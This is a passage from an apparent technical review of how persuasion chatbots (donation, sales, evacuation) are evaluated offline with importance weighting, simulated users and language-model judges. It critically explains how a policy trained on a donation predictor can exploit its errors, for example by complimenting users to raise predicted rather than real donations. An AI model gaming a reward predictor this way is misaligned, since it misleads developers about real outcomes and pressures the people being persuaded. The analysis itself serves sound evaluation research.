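0.8 × 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.4) + 0.2 × 4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.06,

which gives the right answer of 0.46. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. For longer dialogues, developers can apply the same correction turn by turn, though large weights still make it noisy. The method of Lin and colleagues that survived a deliberately reversed predictor is based on this idea.

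#### Lines the data never contain

Both methods fail when the new policy says things that the old one never said. Suppose that the new policy uses A 10% of the time, B 40% of the time and a new line, C, for the remaining 50%. No recorded dialogue contains C. Importance weighting gives

0.8 × 0.125 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.23.

This counts only the donations that follow A and B. Depending on how users respond to C, the true donation rate could be from 0.23 to 0.73. Dividing by the average weight, a common way to reduce noise, gives 0.46, but this assumes that C works as well as the new policy's mixture of A and B.

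The doubly robust estimate is 0.23 + 0.5 × f(C), where f(C) is the predicted donation rate after line C. Recorded outcomes can correct the predictions for A and B, but not for C. If the predicted rate after C is 80% and the true rate is 20%, the estimated overall donation rate is 0.63, while the true overall rate is 0.33. A policy trained to raise the predictor's score would tend to find lines like C, because there are no recorded decisions to correct the predictor's errors on them.

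Limiting the policy to recorded sentences helps only partly. The 2026 system by Zeng and colleagues usually retrieves the persuader's next line from PersuasionForGood, and uses a language model to write one only when no recorded line matches the context well enough. Most individual sentences therefore occur in the data. But the policy can put them in a different order and after different replies, and the whole sequence needs a counterpart in the data.

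Before trusting an estimate, a developer can check for this problem by averaging the importance weights. The average is 1 when the old policy could have produced everything the new one might produce. In the example with C it is 0.5, because half of the new policy's output is missing from the data. The check is less reliable for long dialogues, because a few rare, enormous weights can dominate the average, and a low value may only mean that the sample contains none of them.

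## Tests with generated dialogues and simulated users

Recorded dialogues don't show how users would have reacted to different lines, so many developers use a program to generate those reactions. Some programs produce only a numerical representation of the user's reply, while others use a language model to write the reply. No real person makes a decision in such a test, so developers often take the outcome from the same predictor that supplied the reward during training.

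### Training and scoring with one predictor

Evaluating a policy with the same predictor that it was trained to maximize is circular. The policy can raise its score by getting larger donations or by finding dialogues that the predictor overrates, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a policy learns to explain how to donate, which raises both the donation and the prediction by 2 cents per dialogue. It also learns to compliment the user, which raises only the prediction, by 5 cents. Its measured gain is 7 cents, although donations rose by only 2 cents. Testing the policy on new users wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would compliment them too and the predictor would make the same mistake.

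Scoring the policy with a second predictor fitted to different dialogues would be a better test, since the two predictors probably wouldn't overrate exactly the same lines. But if both sets of dialogues come from the same dataset, neither set shows how users respond to lines that no persuader in that dataset tried.

### The KDDI policies

In their 2024 experiment on PersuasionForGood, Zeng and colleagues used one donation predictor throughout. They represented every utterance as an embedding and then proceeded as follows:

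1. They replaced the persuader's lines in each dialogue with persuader lines drawn at random from the dataset.
2. A generator network produced an embedding of the persuadee's next reply. Its inputs were the persuadee's previous utterance, the new line, an estimate of the persuadee's personality and random noise.
3. They built 100 alternative versions of the dataset in this way, half with a predicted total above the recorded one and half below.
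4. A Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available choice, learned to pick one of 100 candidate lines at each turn.
5. The donation predictor scored the finished dialogues.

Zeng and colleagues used the same predictor to balance the generated data, reward the policy and measure the result. The generated replies are lists of numbers, not text, so nobody can read a finished dialogue to see whether the persuadee agreed. They leave that question to future work.

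The 2025 causal discovery paper changes the first step. Zeng and colleagues use an algorithm to search for cause-and-effect links between the strategies of persuadees and persuaders, then use these links to choose the replacement lines. The links they use run from what the persuadee says to what the persuader says next, so they describe how human persuaders reacted. For example, persuaders often answered questions with logical appeals. The links don't show whether that reaction raises donations. The Q-network learns that from the donation predictor.

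Both papers compare predicted totals with a recorded total of $477.62:

| System | Predicted total | Difference from recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, without personality estimates | $453.02 | −$24.60 |
| 2024, with personality estimates | $506.82 | +$29.20 |
| 2025, random lines | $496.15 | +$18.53 |
| 2025, lines chosen by causal links | $508.78 | +$31.16 |

If these totals cover all 997 dialogues left after removing donations above $20, the largest gain is 3.1 cents per dialogue. A predictor that overestimates donations by 3 cents per generated dialogue would produce about the same gain even if people gave no more than before.

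Selection alone could create such a bias. Suppose all 100 versions of a dialogue would lead to the same donation, and the predictor's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.25 cents. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so choosing the version with the highest score would produce an average apparent gain of about 3.1 cents. For comparison, the group's 2026 predictor had a typical error of 44 cents on real dialogues.

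The recorded total also depends on chance. It averages $0.48 per dialogue, more than the $0.35 that Wang and colleagues reported, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference. If donations of up to $20 have a standard deviation of $1, the total for 997 people would typically vary by about $32 from one group to the next, which is as large as the biggest gain.

A 2024 experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the predictor overrates generated dialogues. They drew the random lines in three ways. In one, greetings could appear in the middle or at the end of a conversation, and the predicted totals were still mostly above the recorded total. Shuffled lines are unlikely to raise more money than lines people wrote in reply to what they had just read. When Zeng and colleagues instead excluded each persuader's first three lines from the draw, the predicted totals fell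 below the recorded one.

One example in the causal discovery paper supports the same conclusion. A persuader started by asking for a small amount, and the persuadee gave 5 cents. Zeng and colleagues replaced that request with a logical appeal. The predicted donation rose to 10 cents when they took the new material from the dataset, but to $1.00 when the generator produced it. Both versions use the same strategy, so most of the increase to $1.00 must come from something other than the strategy.

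Both papers plot the generated replies beside the real ones to show that the generated replies are realistic, and in the best case many of the points lie close together. But a generator that reproduced the original reply regardless of the new line would also pass this check. Zeng and colleagues cite higher Q-values as further support, but these are the Q-network's estimates of the predictor's score.

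The circular design doesn't guarantee a gain, since the 2024 system without personality estimates scored below the recorded total. However, the effect of causal links is hard to judge. The 2025 baseline's total of $496.15 is identical to that of a 2024 system with personality estimates, but the 2025 paper doesn't mention such estimates when it describes the baseline. The system with causal links totaled $1.96 more than the best 2024 system, or about 0.2 cents per dialogue.

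### A predicted total of $3,008.50

The generative framework paper reports much larger totals. Zeng and colleagues generated 50 alternative versions of the data with each of several methods and averaged the predicted totals. They used the same kind of generator as before and a second kind based on quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of an outcome instead of its mean. The table gives the totals, with the amount per dialogue in brackets:

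| Generator and choice of lines | 300 annotated dialogues | All 1,017 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Original, random | $487.09 ($1.62) | |
| Original, causal links | $573.68 ($1.91) | $1,958.12 ($1.93) |
| Original, causal links and personality | $753.20 ($2.51) | $3,008.50 ($2.96) |
| Quantile regression, random | $562.27 ($1.87) | |
| Quantile regression, causal links | $697.55 ($2.33) | $2,757.70 ($2.71) |
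| Quantile regression, causal links and personality | $697.58 ($2.33) | $2,905.03 ($2.86) |

These predictions are for the generated data, before the Q-network chooses anything. The largest works out to $2.96 per dialogue, more than eight times the $0.35 average in PersuasionForGood and more than the $2 payment for the task.

Large donations could explain part of the difference, because this paper caps them at $10 instead of leaving them out. The 20 dialogues with donations above $20 therefore add $200. If the other 997 add $477.62 or less, the recorded total with the cap is at most about $678, or $0.67 per dialogue. The highest predicted total is still more than four times as large.

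The $10 cap also means that the average prediction of $2.96 is within the range of donations used to train the predictor. The predictor need not have returned amounts larger than any in its training data, but it returned large amounts too often. If no prediction exceeded $10, at least 12% of the generated dialogues must have had a predicted donation above $2. This is probably because the generated embeddings differ from those of real sentences, and the predictor had no recorded donations for embeddings like these to learn from.

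The results for random lines support this explanation. At $0.35 each, 300 real dialogues would bring in $105, but the predictor gives $487.09 for 300 dialogues with randomly chosen persuader lines. Most of the apparent improvement therefore appears without causal links or personality estimates. Zeng and colleagues say that the close match between predicted and recorded totals on real dialogues gives credence to the totals for generated ones, but that match does not test the predictor on embeddings that no real person produced.

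The totals are higher on the full dataset mostly because it has 3.39 times as many dialogues. With the original generator and causal links, the total rose by a factor of 3.41, so the amount per dialogue hardly changed. With personality estimates added, the amount per dialogue rose by 18%. The researchers attribute the higher totals to causal discovery, which they expect to work better with more data.

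### A simulated persuadee

For their 2026 system, Zeng and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write the simulated persuadee's replies. They generated 1,000 dialogues for training and 240 to test each version of the policy. The policy chose among 27 strategies, and a retrieval program found a line to match each choice.

The sample dialogue in the paper shows how the simulation can go wrong. The persuader asks how much the persuadee would like to give, and Mistral, playing the persuadee, replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and explains how many children the money could feed. The simulated persuadee has begun to ask the persuader for a donation. The line is still labeled with the strategy for a persuadee who names an amount, and a donation predictor could make the same mistake.

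The reward combines predicted agreement and donation with a penalty for a predicted change of mind. Zeng and colleagues compared versions with and without personality estimates, with two ways of measuring agreement, and with and without the penalty. Policies that used personality estimates generally had higher cumulative rewards. The policy with the highest predicted donations used both personality estimates and the penalty, and also had fewer or smaller predicted changes of mind.

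The experiment could not measure retractions, because a simulated persuadee never reaches the private box where a real one could break a promise. Zeng and colleagues still conclude that the penalty reduces retractions after the persuadee has agreed. Their result shows that training the policy to lower a predictor's output did lower that output. The predictor explained only 6% of the variation in real changes of mind.

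Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their evaluation relies on predicted rewards instead of feedback from people, so errors in the reward and personality predictors may propagate into the policy. They add that the simulated persuadee may be biased or unrealistic. The program that identifies strategies is another source of error, with an accuracy of 68.3% on real dialogues.

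### The argument for testing without people

In the causal discovery paper, Zeng and colleagues justify avoiding field trials by arguing that generated data let researchers study new interventions without, for example, persuading people to invest in the stock market to see what happens to them in a crash. In the generative framework paper, they add that field experiments can be prohibitive and that their method can still produce plausible sequences of events.

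These are good reasons to begin with generated dialogues. Researchers can use them to find a policy that repeats itself or ignores questions before anyone has to talk to it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no study with real users, and they expect their policies to need refinement once people interact with them.

The ethical argument for avoiding an experiment is weaker for small donations than for medicines or investments. The participants in PersuasionForGood had only a small payment at stake, and another research group ran a similar test with 15 people. Even when the argument is good, it does not make the predicted totals more accurate.

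### Reading the donation from the transcript

That test comes from Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. Their premise is that it is easier to spot a mistake in a finished conversation than to avoid it at the time. GPT-3.5 reads a PersuasionForGood dialogue and suggests improvements to three of the persuader's lines. The researchers' program substitutes one of the improved lines, and a second copy of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 real dialogues, writes the rest of the conversation. They fine-tuned this copy because ordinary language models were too agreeable when playing the donor. They also trained a "hard" version on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest donations.

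GPT-3.5 then labels each new dialogue with a donation. It first checks whether the donor has reached a decision and, if so, extracts the amount from the transcript, using five labelled dialogues as examples. The policy, a language model with 7 billion parameters, trains on the original and regenerated dialogues together.

Labels read from the transcript record the amounts users promised, so they can be much too high when users break those promises. The five examples may reduce this error, since Hong and colleagues chose them to match the dataset's average reward.

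They also discard every dialogue in which the donor reaches no decision, which can make a persuader look better. Suppose that 40 of 100 simulated donors promise $1, 30 refuse and 30 never decide. The average is $0.57 among the 70 who decided, but $0.40 among all 100 if the undecided give nothing. In PersuasionForGood, people who had said nothing definite still had to enter an amount.

What sets this study apart is that Hong and colleagues tested the same six systems on real and simulated users. Fifteen people talked to each system three times, and could keep whatever they did not donate from $2. GPT-3.5 also played four kinds of donor (philanthropic, caring, unfriendly and sceptical) in 400 conversations per system. The average donations were:

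| System | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on regenerated dialogues | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues written from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to choose a strategy each turn | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to search ahead | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Imitation of the best regenerated dialogues | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Imitation of the best human dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 |

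The two systems trained by reinforcement learning rank highest in both tests. Among the other systems, real users gave more to the two prompted ones, while simulated users gave more to the two that imitate dialogues.

The size of the improvement differs even more between simulated and real users. Hong and colleagues' system raised 45 cents more than the first prompted system from simulated users, but only 6 cents more from real ones. The standard error is about 2 cents for the simulated difference and, if each system had 45 conversations with real users, about 13 cents for the real one. The simulated estimate is much more precise, but it may be several times too large.

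Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the mix of users. Half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the real donors, and the new system is best at answering doubts. This can explain why the prompted systems did worse in simulation, but not why the new system raised more from a harder audience. Simulated sceptics may give in more easily than real ones once their objection is answered. GPT-3.5 also helped to write the training dialogues, so the policy may have learned arguments that work particularly well on GPT-3.5.

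### Rewarding a reply for resembling an expert's

A developer can avoid predicting the user's decision. *AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a telemarketing model trained by comparing its replies with those of expert salespeople. The main part of the reward is higher when the model's written reasoning is fluent and makes the expert's reply more probable. The other three parts measure similarity in meaning, similarity in length and correct formatting.

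With this reward, the model gains little by producing strange lines that a purchase predictor might score too highly. But the reward does not depend on the customer's decision, so the model is also rewarded for copying an expert whose customer hung up.

The researchers had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 10 on six sales skills. The average rose from 5.46 for the original model to 6.49 for the complete system. The paper describes this evaluation as a scalable alternative to online A/B tests, in which a company tries different versions on real customers. Thirty sales professionals also played customers and compared pairs of replies, preferring the complete system to the original model in 88.5% of cases. Neither evaluation recorded purchases, so the results concern the quality of the sales talk.

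Some of the detailed scores also suggest that better sales talk need not be more accurate. In handling objections, the complete system scored 6.22 on meeting the user's needs, compared with 5.22 for a model trained only by imitation, but their scores on factual correctness were nearly the same (4.65 and 4.64).

### Persuading residents to evacuate

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an evacuation system that learns from the decision a resident states at the end of each dialogue. An operator tries to persuade the resident to leave before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, a Q-function chooses one of several persuasion styles based on earlier operators, and a language model writes the operator's line. The reward is 1 at the last turn if the resident agrees to leave and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues trained the Q-function on some residents and tested it on others with different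 circumstances.

They compared it with a language model that had no examples and with one that retrieved examples from all the operators. GPT-4o-mini first played the residents, and then human volunteers took over the role. Adding up the published results for individual residents gives the following numbers of successful conversations:

| Test | No examples | Retrieved examples | Learned choice of style |
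|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all residents | 22 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Human, all residents | 42 of 54 | 35 of 54 | 44 of 54 |
| Simulated, new residents | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Human, new residents | 24 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy had the lowest average success rate with simulated residents (63%) and the highest with people (79%). The model without examples averaged 81% with simulated residents and 74% with people. These averages give every resident equal weight, although the number of human conversations per system ranged from 2 to 15 across residents. If every human conversation counts equally instead, the learned policy leads the model without examples by two conversations out of 54, and the two systems tie on new residents.

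In slides for a conference talk, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the simulated residents caused the reversal. They may be right, but with so few conversations, chance could also have produced it. In the simulation, the model without examples did better by only about 1.5 standard errors.

Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the simulation using what they had learned from the volunteers. One simulated resident, stranded with passengers in wheelchairs, now refused to leave without a definite transport plan. Another wanted to compare the costs of staying and leaving. The learned policy's success rate rose to 92%, while a policy that used the same wrong style throughout reached 51%. The new simulation is more useful for development because it separates good choices of style from bad ones. But Zhang and colleagues changed the language-model judge and the operators' instructions at the same time,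 so the improvement can't be attributed to the changes in the residents alone. They had also already seen the human results, so the 92% is not an independent prediction of how people would behave.

Another weakness of the reward is that it depends on whether the resident agrees to leave, not on whether they do. A human operator persuaded the stranded resident in seven turns by promising a van. A language-model operator said that no vehicle was available and failed after 15 turns. If there were no van, the operator who promised one would still get the higher reward.

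### How simulated users differ from real ones

Until recently, there was little systematic evidence on whether simulated users are good substitutes for people in evaluations. *SimulatorArena* (October 2025) reported that no benchmark existed for checking this.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) directly compares simulated users with people. In 165 tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service problems, 451 people and 31 language-model simulators played the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, AI agents solved more tasks with them than with people. The simulated customers also rated the agents more positively than people did.

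A language-model judge may not detect that simulated users are unrealistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge rated the quality of simulated users at 0.851 on average and that of users in reference dialogues at 0.772. Part of the gap comes from length, because the simulated conversations had more turns and the scoring rules favour sustained follow-up. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend least on length, the scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper attributes the rest of the gap partly to the simulated users' cooperative and wordy style, which the judge treats as fluency. That style is unrealistic, so it can raise a simulated user's realism score when it should lower it.

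Excessive cooperation by simulated users probably matters more in persuasion than in customer service, because a persuadee who is too helpful makes the donation that the test is supposed to measure. A customer who is too helpful supplies an order number without being asked, but still wants the same refund.

Simulated users' cooperation may raise some policies' success rates more than others', which could lead developers to choose the wrong policy. An equal increase would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose that half of real users have doubts about the charity. A blunt fundraiser gets donations from 10% of the doubters and 60% of the rest. A careful one, who asks about doubts and answers them, gets donations from 60% of the doubters but only 50% of the rest, because some lose patience. Overall, the careful fundraiser gets donations from 55% of real users and the blunt one from 35%. But if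 only 10% of simulated users have doubts, the blunt fundraiser does better in simulation, with 55% to the careful one's 51%.

A developer who knows how common doubts are can correct this example by giving simulated doubters more weight, but the correction fails if simulated doubters behave differently from real ones. The evacuation study suggests that this can happen, because people raise objections that nobody wrote into the simulation. Zhang and colleagues report that language-model operators persuaded 77% to 84% of human volunteers who kept to the expected script, but only 47% to 60% of those who made new demands.

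## Tests against human and model judges

A simulated user takes part in a conversation, whereas a judge reads it afterwards and answers a question about it. The judge can be a person or a language model. Developers ask judges three kinds of question, and different evidence settles each one:

| Question | What settles the answer |
|---|---|
| What did the user say they would do? | The words of the transcript |
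| Was the conversation good? | The opinion of the user or of other readers |
| Would this persuade someone? | A measured change in what people think or do |

An outcome predictor estimates a recorded decision, so the closest comparison is with a judge's forecast of persuasion. The judge must be asked what amount of money the person will enter, because a persuasiveness rating from 1 to 5 cannot be compared directly with that amount.

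Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 read off the persuadee's stated decision. That decision is useful evidence for a forecast, but many persuadees break their promises. The quality of the conversation is part of the true objective, since a charity may care whether donors enjoyed the chat, but it is weak evidence of a predictor's accuracy because a pleasant chat can end without a donation.

### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

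Designers of health campaigns often show draft messages to members of the audience, ask how persuasive each one is, and use the one rated highest. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58% of them, not significantly different from chance. If the comparisons were independent, guessing would give a rate between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time, so the ratings may contain some information, but not much. In 35 studies where messages could be ranked by both rating and effect, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05.

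Other researchers had reported much better results. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 40 cases, Dillard, Weber and Vail found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual persuasiveness. But theirs is a correlation across people: those who find a message more persuasive tend to end up closer to what it recommends. Choosing a message requires a correlation across messages, which can have the opposite sign. Suppose that equal numbers of two kinds of smoker see each of two advertisements:

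| Smokers | Rating of ad A | Quit after ad A | Rating of ad B | Quit after ad B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to quit | 8 | 40% | 7 | 50% |
| Committed | 3 | 0% | 2 | 10% |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **20%** | **4.5** | **30%** |

Smokers who give higher ratings quit more often, whichever ad they see. Yet ad B makes more people quit than ad A, despite its lower ratings. A fundraiser who asks people how convincing a chatbot was could have the same problem, because keen donors may praise any chatbot.

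Researchers still dispute how far this objection goes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted advertising, defends the use of ratings. It cites a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, in which vaping prevention ads that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Such a trial justifies choosing ads by their ratings only if it shows that higher-rated ads have larger effects, because a link between a viewer's rating and the same viewer's later attitude could come from differences between viewers rather than between ads.

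Measured attitudes seem to be a better guide than ratings of persuasiveness. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. It finds that the variations' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A developer could therefore randomly assign users to two chatbots and ask them afterwards what they intend to do, instead of asking anyone how persuasive the chatbot was. The pattern might not hold for a policy trained to extract promises, like the pushy chatbot in the earlier example.

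### Forecasts by experts and language models

Professional experience does not seem to make people much better at predicting how persuasive a message will be. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict these effects, and both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the average effect, and once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Highly experienced practitioners did no better.

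Some of the apparent failure may come from noise in the measured effects. The experiment had 67,215 responses, or about 390 per message. An average of 390 responses has a standard error of about 0.05 standard deviations, which could be as large as the real differences between messages on one issue. If so, even a perfect forecaster would often seem to pick the wrong message.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022) reports a better result for experts. In that study, 1,034 people forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. The forecasts correlated with the measured effects, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. However, every group overestimated the effects. Because it tested only seven messages, the study is weaker evidence about choosing messages than the experiment by Broockman and colleagues.

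Language models have done well on the broader task of predicting experimental results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, which matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. In the published version, accuracy remained high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results cannot explain it.

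The published version also found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, and that correlations were lower in a second collection, with 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy tests many treatments against the same outcome, which is closer to a chatbot developer's task of choosing between replies to one user. Forecasting across 70 unrelated experiments is probably easier because their effects differ more. Landesberg's judge likewise did worse when comparing replies to the same prompt than across all replies.

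#### Where model judges go wrong

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models with people who posted an opinion online and then confirmed whether a reply had changed it. The models and the posters responded to the same strongest cues but differed on subtler ones. New content and assertive language had more influence on people, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and had certain surface formatting. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A policy trained to score well with such a judge could learn to format its replies neatly and cite its credentials, with less effect on users than the scores suggest.

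Every model became more resistant to persuasion when the researchers asked it to observe the exchange as a third party instead of playing the person who had posted. A developer could therefore change a chatbot's measured success rate by rewriting the judge's instructions.

When a model is asked to choose between two messages, their order can also affect its choice. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models overwhelmingly chose whichever message came second, and their accuracy was low when the order was random. If a judge picks the second message 80% of the time regardless of content, its accuracy is 80% when the winner always comes second, 20% when the winner always comes first, and 50% when the order is random. A developer can ask about each pair in both orders and discard contradictory answers. Direct comparison may still be worthwhile,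 since it greatly improved selection in Landesberg's experiment.

### Agreement between judges

Developers often check a model judge against human raters, who may not agree among themselves. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two people made the same choice only 56% of the time. The model judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. On average, about 65% of the raters sided with the majority, which is a fairer comparison for the model's 72% than the 56% is, because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's. The model seems to be a good substitute for a typical rater, but the comparison did not measure whether either argument changed anyone's opinion.

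In *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues (2026) also compared a model's satisfaction scores with human ratings. They generated 5,200 dialogues about phones and phone plans between simulated customers and 13 versions of a sales agent. A language model, Qwen-14B, scored each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and three people rated 104 of the dialogues. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the average human rating was 0.78.

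Krawczyk and colleagues then trained two smaller models to predict Qwen's scores. One used the text, and the other used measures such as the numbers of offers, acceptances and rejections. On test dialogues, the text model had an R² of 0.92 against Qwen's scores and 0.81 against the human ratings. The other model had 0.87 and 0.78. All four values are far higher than the 0.155 for the KDDI donation predictor, but scores and ratings are much easier to predict than donations because raters see only the transcript.

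The most important measure in the second model was acceptances minus cancellations, divided by the number of turns. Satisfaction scores therefore partly reflect whether the simulated customer agreed to buy, so a high score is not independent evidence that the agent treated the customer well. Krawczyk and colleagues also found higher satisfaction when agents kept making offers after a rejection, and they recommend persistence. That advice is risky without tests on real customers, who can become annoyed and leave.

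The correlation of 0.78 also does not establish whether Qwen can rank the 13 agents. It may mostly reflect the difference between successful sales and short, failed conversations. If the human-rated dialogues were divided evenly among the agents, each agent had only eight, too few for a reliable comparison.

#### From ratings to decisions

Raters can all agree and still be wrong about a decision. For example, three people and a language model may all read "I'll give 50 cents" as a promise to donate, and the persuadee may then donate nothing. Adding more raters would reduce the effect of individual mistakes but would not correct a mistake that all the raters share.

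Correlations make the gap easy to quantify. Let a be the correlation between a model judge and human raters, and b the correlation between the raters and recorded decisions. The correlation between the judge and the decisions can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.78 and an illustrative b = 0.41, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the decisions can range from −0.25 to 0.89. If the judge's departures from the human ratings are unrelated to the decisions, the correlation is ab, or 0.32. It could be higher if the judge detects hesitation that people miss, or negative if the judge overrates exactly the users who break their promises.

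A developer who has records of users' decisions can test the judge's forecasts directly against those records, both across users and across chatbots, as with an outcome predictor.

### Dividing one rating among the turns

Some developers ask a language model to judge how much each utterance contributed to the result. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) used recorded video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt.

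Lee and colleagues gave the language model o3-mini the transcript and one participant's rating, and told it to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances. Each score could be positive, negative or zero, but the scores had to add up to the rating. A second version also included descriptions of the listener's facial expressions, gaze and voice. The researchers then trained a small reward model to reproduce these scores from text alone, and used it to train another language model, Llama 2, by reinforcement learning.

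They compared this with other ways to get a reward for each turn. RRD learns turn scores by regression on the overall ratings. Another method uses only the listener's facial expression. GELI, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, combines the overall rating with facial expressions using a hand-designed formula. Crowd workers read a conversation and the systems' next replies, then chose the systems that best met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of samples on which the workers chose each system. The last column comes from SODA, a separate collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5.

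| Training of Llama 2 | Connection | Interestingness | Would talk to again | Would talk to again (SODA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20.7 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| RRD | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Facial expression only | 12.7 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| GELI | 27.0 | 19.3 | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| o3-mini, words only | 23.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| o3-mini, words and behaviour | 25.0 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

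On the video conversations, both o3-mini versions beat the original Llama 2 on these criteria, while RRD did much worse than the original. GELI did slightly better than either o3-mini version on connection and on willingness to talk again, so the main advantage of o3-mini is that nobody has to design a formula. On SODA, the words-only version lost its lead. Lee and colleagues trained each system only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. The crowd workers also judged single replies, so their ratings are only an indirect measure of how a participant feels after half an hour.

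#### What would show that the division is right

Turn scores can add up to the right total even when the individual scores are wrong. A rating of 60 over three turns could be divided into 20, 20 and 20, or 0, 60 and 0, or 100, −80 and 40. Lee and colleagues report that their reward model's turn scores add up to the real rating with a mean squared error of about 25, compared with 245 for always predicting the mean. The corresponding R² of about 0.90 is very high for a survey answer predicted from words, and would need confirming on new speakers. But these figures measure only the error in the total, which would be the same for all three divisions in the example.

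They also checked whether turns scored higher when the listener looked pleased. The difference was −0.001 for the words-only version, so its scores were essentially unrelated to the listener's expression. It was 0.012 for the version with behaviour. Even a larger difference would not prove the division right, since people smile out of politeness.

A model that is shown the rating can also explain any result in hindsight. A developer could test for this by giving it the same transcript with a high rating and then a low one. If a joke scores well with the high rating and badly with the low one, the scores reflect the rating more than the joke. Rewording the prompt is another useful check, since Lee and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can alter the scores significantly.

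Only an experiment can establish what an utterance contributed. At a suitable point in a conversation, the system would randomly send either a line that the model scores highly or an ordinary alternative, and then continue as usual. If the model scores the line 10 cents higher than the alternative, average donations should also be 10 cents higher with that line. With a standard deviation of 48 cents, the developer would need about 360 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing every line this way is impossible, but a developer could test a few common types, such as compliments and explanations of how to donate.

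### Correcting cheap judgements with a few real outcomes

A judge can be useful despite being biased if the developer measures the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a small number of real outcomes. Suppose there are n dialogues with recorded decisions and N others without them. The estimate of the average decision is

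(1/N) Σ f(h_j) − (1/n) Σ [f(h_i) − Y_i],

where j runs over the N dialogues without recorded decisions and i over the n with them. The first term is the average prediction. The second is the predictor's average overestimate, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(s²_{f−Y}/n + s²_f/N),

where s_{f−Y} is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and s_f that of the predictions.

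Suppose that a charity's chatbot has talked to 10,400 people who will pay later, if at all. A language model reads every transcript and predicts the payment. Tracing payments is expensive, so the charity picks 400 people at random and traces only theirs. The results are as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average prediction, 10,000 untraced people | $0.50 |
| Average prediction, 400 traced people | $0.52 |
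| Average payment, 400 traced people | $0.34 |
| Standard deviation of payments | $0.50 |
| Standard deviation of predictions | $0.30 |
| Standard deviation of prediction errors | $0.40 |

The model overestimates by $0.52 − $0.34 = $0.18, so the corrected estimate is $0.50 − $0.18 = $0.32, give or take 4 cents. The 400 payments alone give $0.34, give or take 5 cents. The predictions alone give $0.50, give or take less than a cent, which is the most precise of the three estimates but far too high.

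#### How much a judge saves

The simple formula can make matters worse if the predictions are mostly noise, because it adds their noise to the estimate. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a version that multiplies every prediction by a constant λ. At λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The best value is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

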